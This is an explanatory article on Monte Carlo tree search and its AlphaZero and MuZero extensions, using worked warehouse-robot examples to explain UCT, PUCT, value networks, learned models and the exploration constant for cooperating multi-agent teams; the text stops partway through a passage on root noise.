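# AlphaZero-Style Tree Search for Teams of Cooperating Agents

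## Team planning and plain Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses an action by growing a tree of possible futures, sampling how they turn out, and averaging the results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, adds a neural network that proposes moves and estimates how good each position is. With this network, AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

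In those games one player moves at a time, but robots on a shared warehouse floor, or units on the same side of a battle, all act at once and toward the same goal. Researchers have adapted AlphaZero's search to such teams in several ways, most of which change one step of the plain method.

### States, actions and values

As an example, two robots in a small warehouse with 20 floor cells must move one parcel from a shelf to the loading dock. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here consists of each robot's cell and whether the parcel is on the shelf, on robot 1, on robot 2, or delivered. Two robots cannot share a cell, so there are 20 × 19 × 4 = 1,520 states. An *action* is what a robot does in one step: drive north, south, east or west, or wait. A *reward* is a number given after each step, here 1 when the parcel reaches the dock and 0 otherwise.

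While robot 2 stays on its charger, robot 1 faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

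The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on. Planners often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose robot 1 holds the parcel three steps from the dock and γ is 0.9. If it drives straight there, the reward comes with the third action and the return is 0.9² = 0.81. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. A policy that picks the direct route or a five-step detour with equal probability has a value of (0.81 + 0.656) / 2, or about 0.73. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If the policy is to drive straight to the dock, waiting one step first has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, compared with 0.81 for setting off at once.

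### One reward for the whole team

With robot 2 switched back on, both robots act in every step and receive the same reward when the parcel arrives, whichever of them carries it. If the two try to enter the same cell, neither moves, so the result of robot 1's "north" depends on what robot 2 does in the same step. The transition and reward functions therefore take a *joint action*, which consists of one action for each agent. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and n agents with d actions each have dⁿ.

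When every agent sees the full state, the planning problem is a multi-agent Markov decision process (MDP). Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that standard MDP methods solve it if the joint action is treated as a single large action. Each agent can then look up the joint action for the current state and carry out its own part, but all agents must hold the same policy. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle, and "1 goes, 2 waits" is exactly as good as "2 goes, 1 waits". If each robot breaks the tie with its own coin flip, half the time they both go or both wait.

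Real robots seldom see the whole floor. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models this by adding a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each observation. Each agent's policy then chooses actions based on the agent's own history of observations and actions. Amato warns against the common shortcut of using only the latest observation, since such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with memory. *SMACv2* (2022), a benchmark in which teams of agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft II, defines its tasks as Dec-POMDPs.

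A count that Amato uses shows how much harder partial views make the problem. If each robot has only two possible observations, "clear ahead" and "blocked ahead", then over three steps it can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. A policy assigns one of five actions to each history, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 policies per robot and about 6 billion pairs of policies. With four steps there are roughly 10²¹ pairs, and with five steps 2 × 10⁴³. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in effect means that the worst-case work grows doubly exponentially. Solving a fully observed MDP takes only polynomial time in the size of the problem, although for a team that size includes every joint action.

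Under *centralised execution*, one planner has all the information at play time and chooses actions for the whole team. Under *decentralised execution*, each agent chooses its own action using only its own observations. A common compromise is to train with all the information but execute with each agent's own observations. Plain tree search fits centralised execution because it starts from a known state and needs a model, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward.

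### Four phases on a small tree

MCTS repeats one procedure many times before each real decision. Each repetition is called a *simulation*, and the number allowed per decision is the simulation budget. A typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) uses "simulation" only for the random part of the procedure.

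A simulation has four phases.

1. **Selection.** Start at the root, which is the current state, and follow the tree downward. At each node whose actions have all had at least one try, a selection rule picks the branch.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a node with an untried action, take that action and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Random playout.** From the new state, act at random, or by some simple fast rule, until the task ends, and note the return. The states along the way do not enter the tree.
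4. **Backup.** Go back up the path to the root. For every action on it, raise the visit count N(s,a) by one and update the running average return Q(s,a).

For example, robot 2 is parked again, and robot 1 carries the parcel with only enough battery for three moves, each left or right. Only two of the eight possible routes end at the dock, and both begin with two moves right. Delivery gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, without discounting. The selection rule tries any untried action first and otherwise picks the action with the highest score. The table shows six simulations from the root, with scores computed by the rule in the next subsection.

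| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path in the tree | Random moves | Return | Left after backup | Right after backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | left | right, left | 0 | Q = 0, N = 1 | untried |
| 2 | 0 | untried | right | right, left | 1 | Q = 0, N = 1 | Q = 1, N = 1 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 2.18 | right, left | right | 0 | Q = 0, N = 1 | Q = 0.50, N = 2 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.55 | right, right | left | 1 | Q = 0, N = 1 | Q = 0.67, N = 3 |
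| 5 | 1.67 | 1.63 | left, left | left | 0 | Q = 0, N = 2 | Q = 0.67, N = 3 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.70 | right, right, left | none | 1 | Q = 0, N = 2 | Q = 0.75, N = 4 |

In simulation 5, left narrowly wins the comparison and is tried again, even though its only try failed and right has the better average. In simulation 6, the search goes back to right, then picks the second right because that branch has succeeded before, and the tree reaches the end of the task.

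When the search budget runs out, most programs choose the root action with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average result, because a high average may come from a few lucky playouts. The two are usually the same action. Browne and colleagues describe a Go program, Erica, that kept searching whenever they differed, which raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

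The table also shows that averaging can underestimate a move's value. After one move to the right, a robot that plays well always delivers, so the true value of right is 1, though a robot that moves at random from there delivers only half the time. Q(right) is 0.75 after four visits because one of them included the bad second move. It rises toward 1 only as later simulations concentrate on the good branch.

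Backing up the best child's value overestimates a position when there are few simulations, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually one that is too high by chance. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Coulom, compared backing up the maximum with backing up the average on 1,500 positions from 9×9 Go, checking each estimate against the result of a search twice as long. With 128 simulations, the average was too low by about 3 points of game score, while the maximum was too high by 37. At 262,144 simulations, the maximum was slightly more accurate. Coulom's own program used a blend that shifted from the average toward the maximum as simulations increased, but the average became the standard choice, and AlphaZero uses it too.

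### The UCT rule

The scores in the table come from UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. At a state s the search follows the action a with the highest value of

UCT(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and c is the exploration constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second is a bonus for actions with few tries. Each visit to an action lowers its bonus by increasing the denominator, while visits to its siblings slowly raise the bonus by increasing ln N(s). In the table, left's bonus grows from 1.18 to 1.67 while the search tries other actions, then falls to 1.27 after left's second visit. Because the logarithm has no upper limit,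 the search never permanently stops trying an action.

The formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts without playing the others too often. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node of the tree as its own bandit, with actions as the machines. For rewards between 0 and 1 and c = √2, the value in the table, a standard inequality guarantees that the chance of an action's true mean lying above its score is at most 1 in N(s)⁴, or 1 in 10,000 after ten visits to the node. The score is therefore an optimistic but defensible estimate of the action's value, and the search picks the action with the highest score. Rewards on another scale need a different c.

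The guarantee assumes that each machine's payouts stay the same over time, but inside a tree they change, because the average return of "right" drifts upward as the search below it improves. Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theoretical contribution was to show that the method still works despite this drift. If the task has a fixed number of steps and the bonus is scaled up by that number, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

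That result describes the long run, so it tells us little about a search with a budget of a few hundred simulations. Browne and colleagues report work by Ramanujan and others on "trap states", from which an opponent can force a win within a few moves. UCT performed poorly in games with many trap states, such as chess. A trap has little effect on the average values until the search has visited the losing line enough times.

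### From Go programs to MuZero

Judging a position by random play predates Monte Carlo tree search. Bruce Abramson tried it on Othello in 1990, and Bernd Brügmann on 9×9 Go in 1993. Their programs ran random playouts from each available move and averaged the scores, but did not selectively search deeper. Go attracted such experiments because nobody had found a good formula for evaluating a position, and because having around 200 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, made exhaustive search infeasible.

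Coulom's 2006 paper combined playouts with a growing search tree and named the method Monte Carlo tree search. Its program, Crazy Stone, won a computer Go tournament, which Coulom attributed largely to luck. In 100-game matches, Crazy Stone won 61% against Indigo, an earlier Monte Carlo program, but only 32% against the hand-built GNU Go at eight minutes per game. UCT appeared the same year, and the Go program MoGo adopted it immediately. According to Plaat, the best programs on the full 19×19 board improved from middling to strong amateur level within a few years and then stalled.

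AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), ended the stall by combining playouts with one neural network for choosing moves and another for evaluating positions. It won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, 4–1. AlphaGo had learned partly from human expert games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone.

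AlphaZero generalised that recipe to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost none of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, does not need to be given the rules. It searches with a learned model, a network that predicts what the search needs to know about the next state and the reward.

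All these programs dealt with a single decision maker or with two opponents taking turns. Extending the method to a team raises two questions. The first is what changes in the search when a trained estimate replaces the random playout and a trained preference ranks the actions before any of them has been tried. The second is how the search has to change when every additional agent multiplies B, the number of moves per position. B is 5 for a single warehouse robot and 25 for the pair. On random game trees of depth D, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B to the power D/2.

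## Value and policy networks in place of random playouts

AlphaZero keeps the tree, visit counts and averaging of plain Monte Carlo tree search and adds one neural network, (p, v) = f(s). For a state s, the network returns a vector p of action probabilities and a number v that estimates the expected outcome from s. The search stores p as the policy prior P(s,a) and uses v in place of a random playout.

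### One simulation, step by step

1. **Select.** Start at the root and follow the action with the highest PUCT score until the path reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** Call the network once on the new state. Add the state to the tree and give each of its actions N = 0, Q = 0 and the prior P from the network. If the game has ended there, use the real result instead of v.
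3. **Back up.** Update N(s,a) and Q(s,a) along the path as in plain search, with v in place of the playout's return.

The selection rule is

PUCT(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √( Σ N(s,b) ) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

where the sum runs over all actions b at state s. Like UCT, the rule adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the average result so far. The bonus is now proportional to the prior, and the 1 in the denominator gives an untried action a finite score, so the search no longer has to try every action once before it can prefer any. In a two-player game the backup also flips the sign of v at every other level, because one side's win is the other side's loss. A cooperating team shares one reward and needs no flip.

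In the earlier example, robot 1 has battery for three moves, and only routes that begin with two moves right reach the dock. Suppose c is 1.5 and the network gives left a prior of 0.4 and right a prior of 0.6. The network estimates a value of 0.7 after one move right and 0.9 after two, where the true value is 1 in both cases. After a move left, it estimates 0.2, where the true value is 0. When no action at a node has been visited, all scores are 0 and the search takes the action with the highest prior.

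| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path in the tree | Value backed up | Left after backup | Right after backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 0.7 (network) | untried | Q = 0.70, N = 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.15 | right, right | 0.9 (network) | untried | Q = 0.80, N = 2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.22 | right, right, right | 1 (delivered) | untried | Q = 0.87, N = 3 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.26 | right, right, right | 1 (delivered) | untried | Q = 0.90, N = 4 |
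| 5 | 1.20 | 1.26 | right, right, right | 1 (delivered) | untried | Q = 0.92, N = 5 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.26 | left | 0.2 (network) | Q = 0.20, N = 1 | Q = 0.92, N = 5 |

With random playouts, the action right got four visits in six simulations and averaged 0.75. With the network, it gets five visits and averages 0.92, and the search reaches the dock in its third simulation. The estimate for left is still wrong. The network would return the same 0.2 if called again on the state after left, so left's average falls only when later simulations go further down that branch and reach actual failures.

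### Noise against systematic error

A playout from an even position returns 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes 100 playouts to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.05. Even then, the average estimates how well random or simple play does from the position, not strong play. A value network always gives the same output for the same input, so its estimate has no sampling noise. It still has errors from imperfect training, and evaluating the position again does not remove them.

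For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues tested how well the value network and random playouts predicted the winner from positions in human expert games. One call to the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 playouts with AlphaGo's fast playout policy. It was nearly as accurate as playouts with AlphaGo's strongest policy network, while using 15,000 times less computation. The fast policy took 2 microseconds per move and matched the human expert's choice 24% of the time. The full policy network matched it 57% of the time but took 3 milliseconds per move, which was too slow for thousands of playouts.

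When the AlphaGo team trained a value network on complete human games, the network memorised results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the policy network played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

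AlphaGo's search combined both kinds of estimate. At each leaf it computed

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

where v is the value network's output, z is the result of one fast playout, and λ sets the mix. In a tournament between versions, AlphaGo with the value network alone (λ = 0) was already stronger than every other Go program. The even mix (λ = 0.5) was clearly the best, and it won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. Silver and colleagues explained this by the different strengths of the two estimates: the network approximates the outcome of strong play that would be too slow to simulate, and the playouts score weaker play exactly.

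AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts in 2017, and no later program in the family brought them back. The direct evidence for dropping them is less clean than the 2016 comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same type of network and the same training method but kept playouts. Master also had handcrafted input features and began its training on human games, so the match cannot isolate the effect of the playouts. It does show that a program with a good enough network can do without them. Early in training, before the network has learned anything useful, playouts still provide information that it lacks.

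Averaging over the tree also softens the network's errors. A traditional chess program backs up the value of the best line for both sides, so one badly overrated position can reach the root. Silver and colleagues argued in the AlphaZero paper that MCTS suffers less from this because errors in different positions of a subtree tend to cancel in the average. They did not test the argument separately, and it fails when a subtree consists entirely of positions of a kind the network overrates, because the average is then as wrong as any single estimate.

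### Narrowing the tree with a prior

An empty Go board has 362 legal moves, including the pass. UCT would have to try each one once before its formula could compare them. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move during training, so these first tries would use nearly a quarter of them, and UCT would also have to try every reply to each move before it could compare the replies. With a prior, the search can ignore most of those moves from the start. PUCT divides visits among moves whose estimated values are equal roughly in proportion to their priors.

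AlphaGo's search worked better when its prior came from a policy network trained to imitate human experts than when it came from a network improved further through self-play. The improved network was the stronger player without search, winning more than 80% of games against the imitator. Silver and colleagues presumed that the reason was diversity, since human players consider several promising moves while the improved network concentrated on the single best one. The prior guides which actions the search explores, so it should put some weight on every action worth checking.

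If the prior for a good move is too low, the search may never try it. Suppose the best move has a prior of 0.001, c is 1.5, and the search rates some other move at 0.5. Until its first visit, the best move has a score of 0.0015 times the square root of the total number of visits. This passes 0.5 only after about 111,000 simulations, and AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. With a prior of exactly 0, the bonus stays at 0 however long the search runs.

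During self-play, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which in this setting concentrates on a few random moves. Any move can then receive a large bonus in some games, and the search can still reject it if its value turns out to be low. AlphaZero kept this noise and scaled it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Its network has to output a probability for every possible action, which takes 4,672 entries for chess and 11,259 for shogi. Six warehouse robots with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions. Sampled MuZero later removed the need to output a probability for every action by searching only a sample of them.

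### Learning from the search

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and learns from games that the program plays against itself. For every position in a game, the program runs a search and turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply π favours the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, which makes π proportional to the visit counts and gives varied openings. After that it let τ approach 0, which always picks the most visited move. The program plays a move drawn from π, and at the end of the game it records the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss from the view of the player to move. Each position thus yields one training example (s, π, z), and the network adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss

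l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + β · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities π and the network's probabilities p, and for a given π it is smallest when p equals π. The last term penalises large parameters, with a small weight β, to prevent overfitting.

Robot 1's search ended with one visit to left and five to right, so with τ = 1 the policy target is 0.17 for left and 0.83 for right. Suppose the network's value for the root was 0.5 and the robot then delivers the parcel, so z is 1. The value term of the loss is 0.25. The policy term is 0.58, and its minimum for this target is 0.45. Training on this example pushes v up from 0.5 toward 1 and the probability of right from 0.6 toward 0.83. In the next search, right starts with a larger prior, so more of the simulations can go into the moves that follow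 it. The loss doesn't require an opponent, so a team can train the same way, with the shared return as z.

Silver and colleagues describe this loop as a form of policy iteration, an old method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and using those estimates to improve it. The search improves the policy because its probabilities are based on the network's estimates for many future positions and on the real results of finished games, whereas p comes from a single evaluation of the current position. Playing complete games with the search then shows how good the improved policy is.

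After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games, so this gap would imply that the network alone wins about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. That win rate is extrapolated from games against opponents of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was only slightly weaker than the 2015 AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and ran a full search on 176 graphics processors.

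The AlphaGo Zero paper also compares the self-taught network with an identical one trained on human games. The network trained on human games predicted professional players' moves better, with 54% correct against 49% for the self-taught network after three days, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Merging the policy and value networks into one also slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction, but it reduced the value error and added around 600 Elo points to playing strength.

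AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training loop. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated self-play games only after it beat the previous best by 55% to 45%, whereas AlphaZero updates a single network continuously. AlphaZero also stopped using the rotations and reflections of the Go board, which have no equivalent in chess. It used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the scale of the exploration noise. Training used 5,000 of Google's AI chips for self-play and 64 more to update the network, and in chess AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In 100-game matches, it won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the strongest shogi program, and won 60 and lost 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

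Only the method is general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Plaat points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### When the search does not improve the policy

A search with very few simulations can make the policy worse. Suppose robot 1 must choose between aisle A, with a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.5, and aisle B, with a prior of 0.4 and a value of 0.6. With c at 1.5, the first three simulations all go to A, and the fourth would try B. If the search stops after three simulations, A gets 100% of the visits. The network then learns to take A every time, which has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 for its original policy.

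In practice, small budgets have done better than this example suggests. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions. To their surprise, MuZero still learned an effective policy. Perhaps errors in individual searches matter less when the network learns from many positions and random noise varies which actions get a visit. Scores were much higher with more simulations per move.

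A larger search budget may not correct the value network's errors. If the network misjudges a type of position, the search wrongly steers toward or away from it. The resulting games then seldom contain the moves that would expose the error, so training on them leaves it in place. AlphaGo Zero, for example, understood ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, though human beginners learn them early. Researchers have since trained opponents that exploit such blind spots in superhuman Go programs.

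The gain from search also depends on the task. In Go, longer searches made MuZero much stronger throughout training. In Ms. Pacman the gain was much smaller, though the network always played better with search than without it. Across 57 Atari games, the trained MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the network's policy directly, because the network had already learned most of what search could add. A team of robots doing quick, reactive work might gain little from planning for the same reason, while tasks that need exact coordination several steps ahead look more like Go.

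### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator that returns the next position for any move. For Go or chess the simulator is a short program, but for a crowded warehouse floor there may not be one. MuZero replaces the simulator with three neural networks.

- The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a *hidden state*, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), which is a block of numbers at the root of the tree.
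- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹).
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, (p, v) = f(s), as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

MuZero calls h once, at the root. Each simulation then follows PUCT through the hidden states in the tree and calls g and f once each at the leaf, so it takes about as much computation as a simulation in AlphaZero. The backup adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the leaf value, each discounted for its delay. Rewards in video games can have any size, so before applying PUCT, MuZero rescales the Q values to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree.

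For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first observation, and feeds the actions that the player really took through g for five steps. At every step the loss compares three predictions with their targets:

l = Σ [ l_r(u, r) + l_v(z, v) + l_p(π, p) ] + β · ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting state and the five steps after it, u is the reward actually received, and π is the result of MuZero's search at that point in the game. In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so for them z is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards and the discounted value from the search at the tenth step.

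The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the real state. A hidden state for the warehouse could leave out the colour of the floor, or the exact position of a robot that has no influence on the delivery, as long as the predicted rewards, values and policies are accurate. MuZero's model is also deterministic, so g returns one next state for each action. Such a model cannot exactly represent a robot whose wheels slip one time in ten, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to later work.

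MuZero, which needs no simulator, slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. On the Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learns without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games but scored little or nothing in a few others. In Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where random play earns no points, R2D2 averaged about 2,000, while MuZero scored 0 and 0.4 respectively. MuZero can plan only toward rewards it has learned to predict from its own play, so it may have the same difficulty with a task that rewards a team only after a long and exact sequence of steps.

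### How model errors grow with depth

MuZero is trained to predict five steps ahead, but its searches look much further. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that a search of 400 simulations reaches an average depth of about 15 in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. To reach that depth, the search applies g about 15 times in a row, each time to the previous result, so an error at an early step carries into all the later ones.

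To see these mistakes, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on the two board games and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, adding a decoder network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They then compared the pictures with what really happened. In the board games, the stones were still correct after a few steps but blurred after about 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball, the paddle and the ghosts went wrong earlier. Over whole games, the Atari predictions stayed close to the true course for five steps and drifted over longer stretches, while the board-game predictions followed it to the end despite several mistakes. Errors were also larger in positions from early in training, which no longer came up in the final network's own games.

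MuZero's search can enter states that cannot occur in the real game, because it checks which moves are legal only at the root. Inside the tree, it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after someone has won. Guei and colleagues found both in a Gomoku search tree, where the impossible boards appeared as blurred pictures. These states did little harm because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

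MuZero plays well even though its model drifts. To find out why, Guei and colleagues examined the averages that the search uses. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew with depth, but averages over 15 or 30 successive values were much more accurate, since some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference. The errors there were consistently in one direction and stayed within a limited range. A constant error need not change the decision, because adding the same amount to the value of every action leaves their order unchanged.

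Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why planning can work despite a faulty model. They treat each value at a leaf as the true value μ plus an error δ, so after many visits Q is μ plus the average of the errors. If that average shrinks to zero, the guarantee that UCT eventually finds the best action still holds. They took this condition from their measurements in Go and Gomoku and did not derive it. The argument also concerns UCT, while MuZero selects with PUCT, so it doesn't guarantee that planning will work on a new task.

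The effect on play depended on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's Go network with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, even when both had 10 seconds per move. On the Atari games, MuZero's scores improved up to about 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Guei and colleagues found that larger searches helped in both board games and made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei's Atari networks had only 2 residual blocks (the standard unit of depth in such networks), against 16 in DeepMind's, and were trained with 18 simulations per move, so a better model might tolerate larger searches before scores fall. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) still lists planning over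 long horizons among the major open challenges for learned models.

Teams could reach the limit sooner, at least where the reward depends on what every agent does. Suppose a model predicts each robot's next cell correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. A five-step prediction is then entirely right 90% of the time for one robot, but only 36% of the time for ten. This overstates the problem when most robots do not affect each other, because MuZero does not need every cell to be right. But when robots do affect each other, as in a narrow aisle, an error about one changes the predicted value of the other robots' actions.

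## The exploration constant

PUCT adds an exploration bonus to each action's average result, and the exploration constant c multiplies that bonus. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and offers two actions with a prior of 0.5 each. Action A has an average value of 0.60 after 80 visits, and action B has 0.50 after 20. The scores are

A: 0.60 + c · 0.5 · 10 / 81 = 0.60 + 0.062c

B: 0.50 + c · 0.5 · 10 / 21 = 0.50 + 0.238c

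The two scores are equal when c is about 0.57. Below that, the search follows A, which has done better so far. Above it, the search follows B, which it has visited less often. With c at 0.3, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.57. With c at 1.5, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.86.

Each visit to an action lowers its bonus, so the search keeps switching to the action with the higher score until the two scores are nearly equal. The table gives B's final share of visits if the values stay at 0.60 and 0.50. The calculation sets the two scores equal and ignores the 1 in the denominator.

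| c | 50 visits | 800 visits | 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 19% |

B's share depends on c and the number of visits N only through c/√N, so a search with four times as many visits needs twice the c to divide them the same way. The share never reaches zero. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, show the same behavior with two slot machines that win 60% and 40% of the time. PUCT never stops playing the worse machine, whose share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

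### Too little and too much exploration

With a small c, one bad early estimate can determine the search's result. Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.8, but the network's first evaluation of B returns 0.2. With equal priors and c at 1.5, the search tries B again after 5 visits to the node. With c at 0.1 it takes about 260 visits, and with c at 0.02 about 6,400. A search with 100 simulations and c at 0.1 therefore ends with 99 visits to A and one to B. Training on those counts lowers B's prior, which makes the next search less likely to correct the mistake.

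With a large c, visits are distributed mostly according to the prior. Suppose action A has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.6, and action B has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.5. With c at 1.5, 100 visits raise A's share only from 10% to 21%, so the program plays B, which is worse. A takes the lead after about 576 visits with c at 1.5, and after about 6,400 with c at 5.

A large c also makes the tree shallow. If a search divided 800 visits evenly among ten actions at every node, each action would get 80 visits at the root and 8 one move later, and the search would run out of visits about three moves ahead. It would depend entirely on the value network to judge any plan whose benefits come later than that.

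### Scale, spread and budget

The threshold of 0.57 holds only for values between 0 and 1. If the same two actions had values of 60 and 50 points, the search would switch to B only when c exceeded 57. *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) describes a milder form of this problem in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its developers had thought that AlphaZero's search scored a loss as −1 and a win as 1, and then learned from the full paper that a loss was 0. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap between A and B is 0.2, so the threshold doubles to 1.13. Copying a constant between programs that use these two scales would therefore halve or double the amount of exploration.

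MuZero's rescaling of values avoids this problem:

Q' = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Schrittwieser and colleagues considered dividing by the largest possible score, but that would have required knowledge of each game. With the rescaling, one setting of c works for games with very different scores. But a single extreme value sets the range for the whole tree. If a collision in the warehouse is worth −100 points and all other routes are worth 5 to 10, one simulated collision rescales the values of those routes to between 0.95 and 1. The bonus then easily outweighs the difference between a good route and a poor one.

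KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, multiplies c by a factor that rises with the standard deviation of the values the search has seen below the node. When a node has few visits, KataGo blends in a typical standard deviation so that two or three early results cannot change the factor much. In a quiet position where every line is worth about 0.9, a difference of 0.01 may matter, but with a fixed c the exploration term would outweigh it. In a sharp fight the averages are less reliable, and the search would explore too little with the same c.

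AlphaZero's c is not really constant either. It grows slowly with the number of visits N to the node, and MuZero uses the same rule:

c(N) = c₁ + ln( (N + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ), with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652

The value of c is 1.25 at a new node and 1.29 after 800 visits, so its growth hardly matters during training. It reaches 1.94 after 19,652 visits and 5.2 after a million. In the first example, B would then receive about 2.5% of a million visits instead of 0.6%. The longest searches, such as those in tournament games, therefore spend somewhat more visits on alternatives than they would with a fixed c.

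### Untried actions and root noise

An action without visits has no average value, so the program must assign it a default, which chess and Go programmers call *first play urgency*. MuZero uses 0, the bottom of its rescaled range. The default can matter as much as c. Suppose c is 1.5, the favourite action has a prior of 0.9 and a steady value of 0.6, and another action has a prior of 0.05. The search first tries the second action after 4 visits to the node if the default is 1, after 18 if it is 0.6, the favourite's value, and after 97 if it is 0.

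A default value of 0 for untried actions is pessimistic only if the other values are positive. In a warehouse task with a reward of −1 per step, every real value is negative. Without rescaling, an untried action would look better than any tried one, and the search would try every action at every node.

The Dirichlet noise at the root works through the same bonus, because it changes the prior:

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

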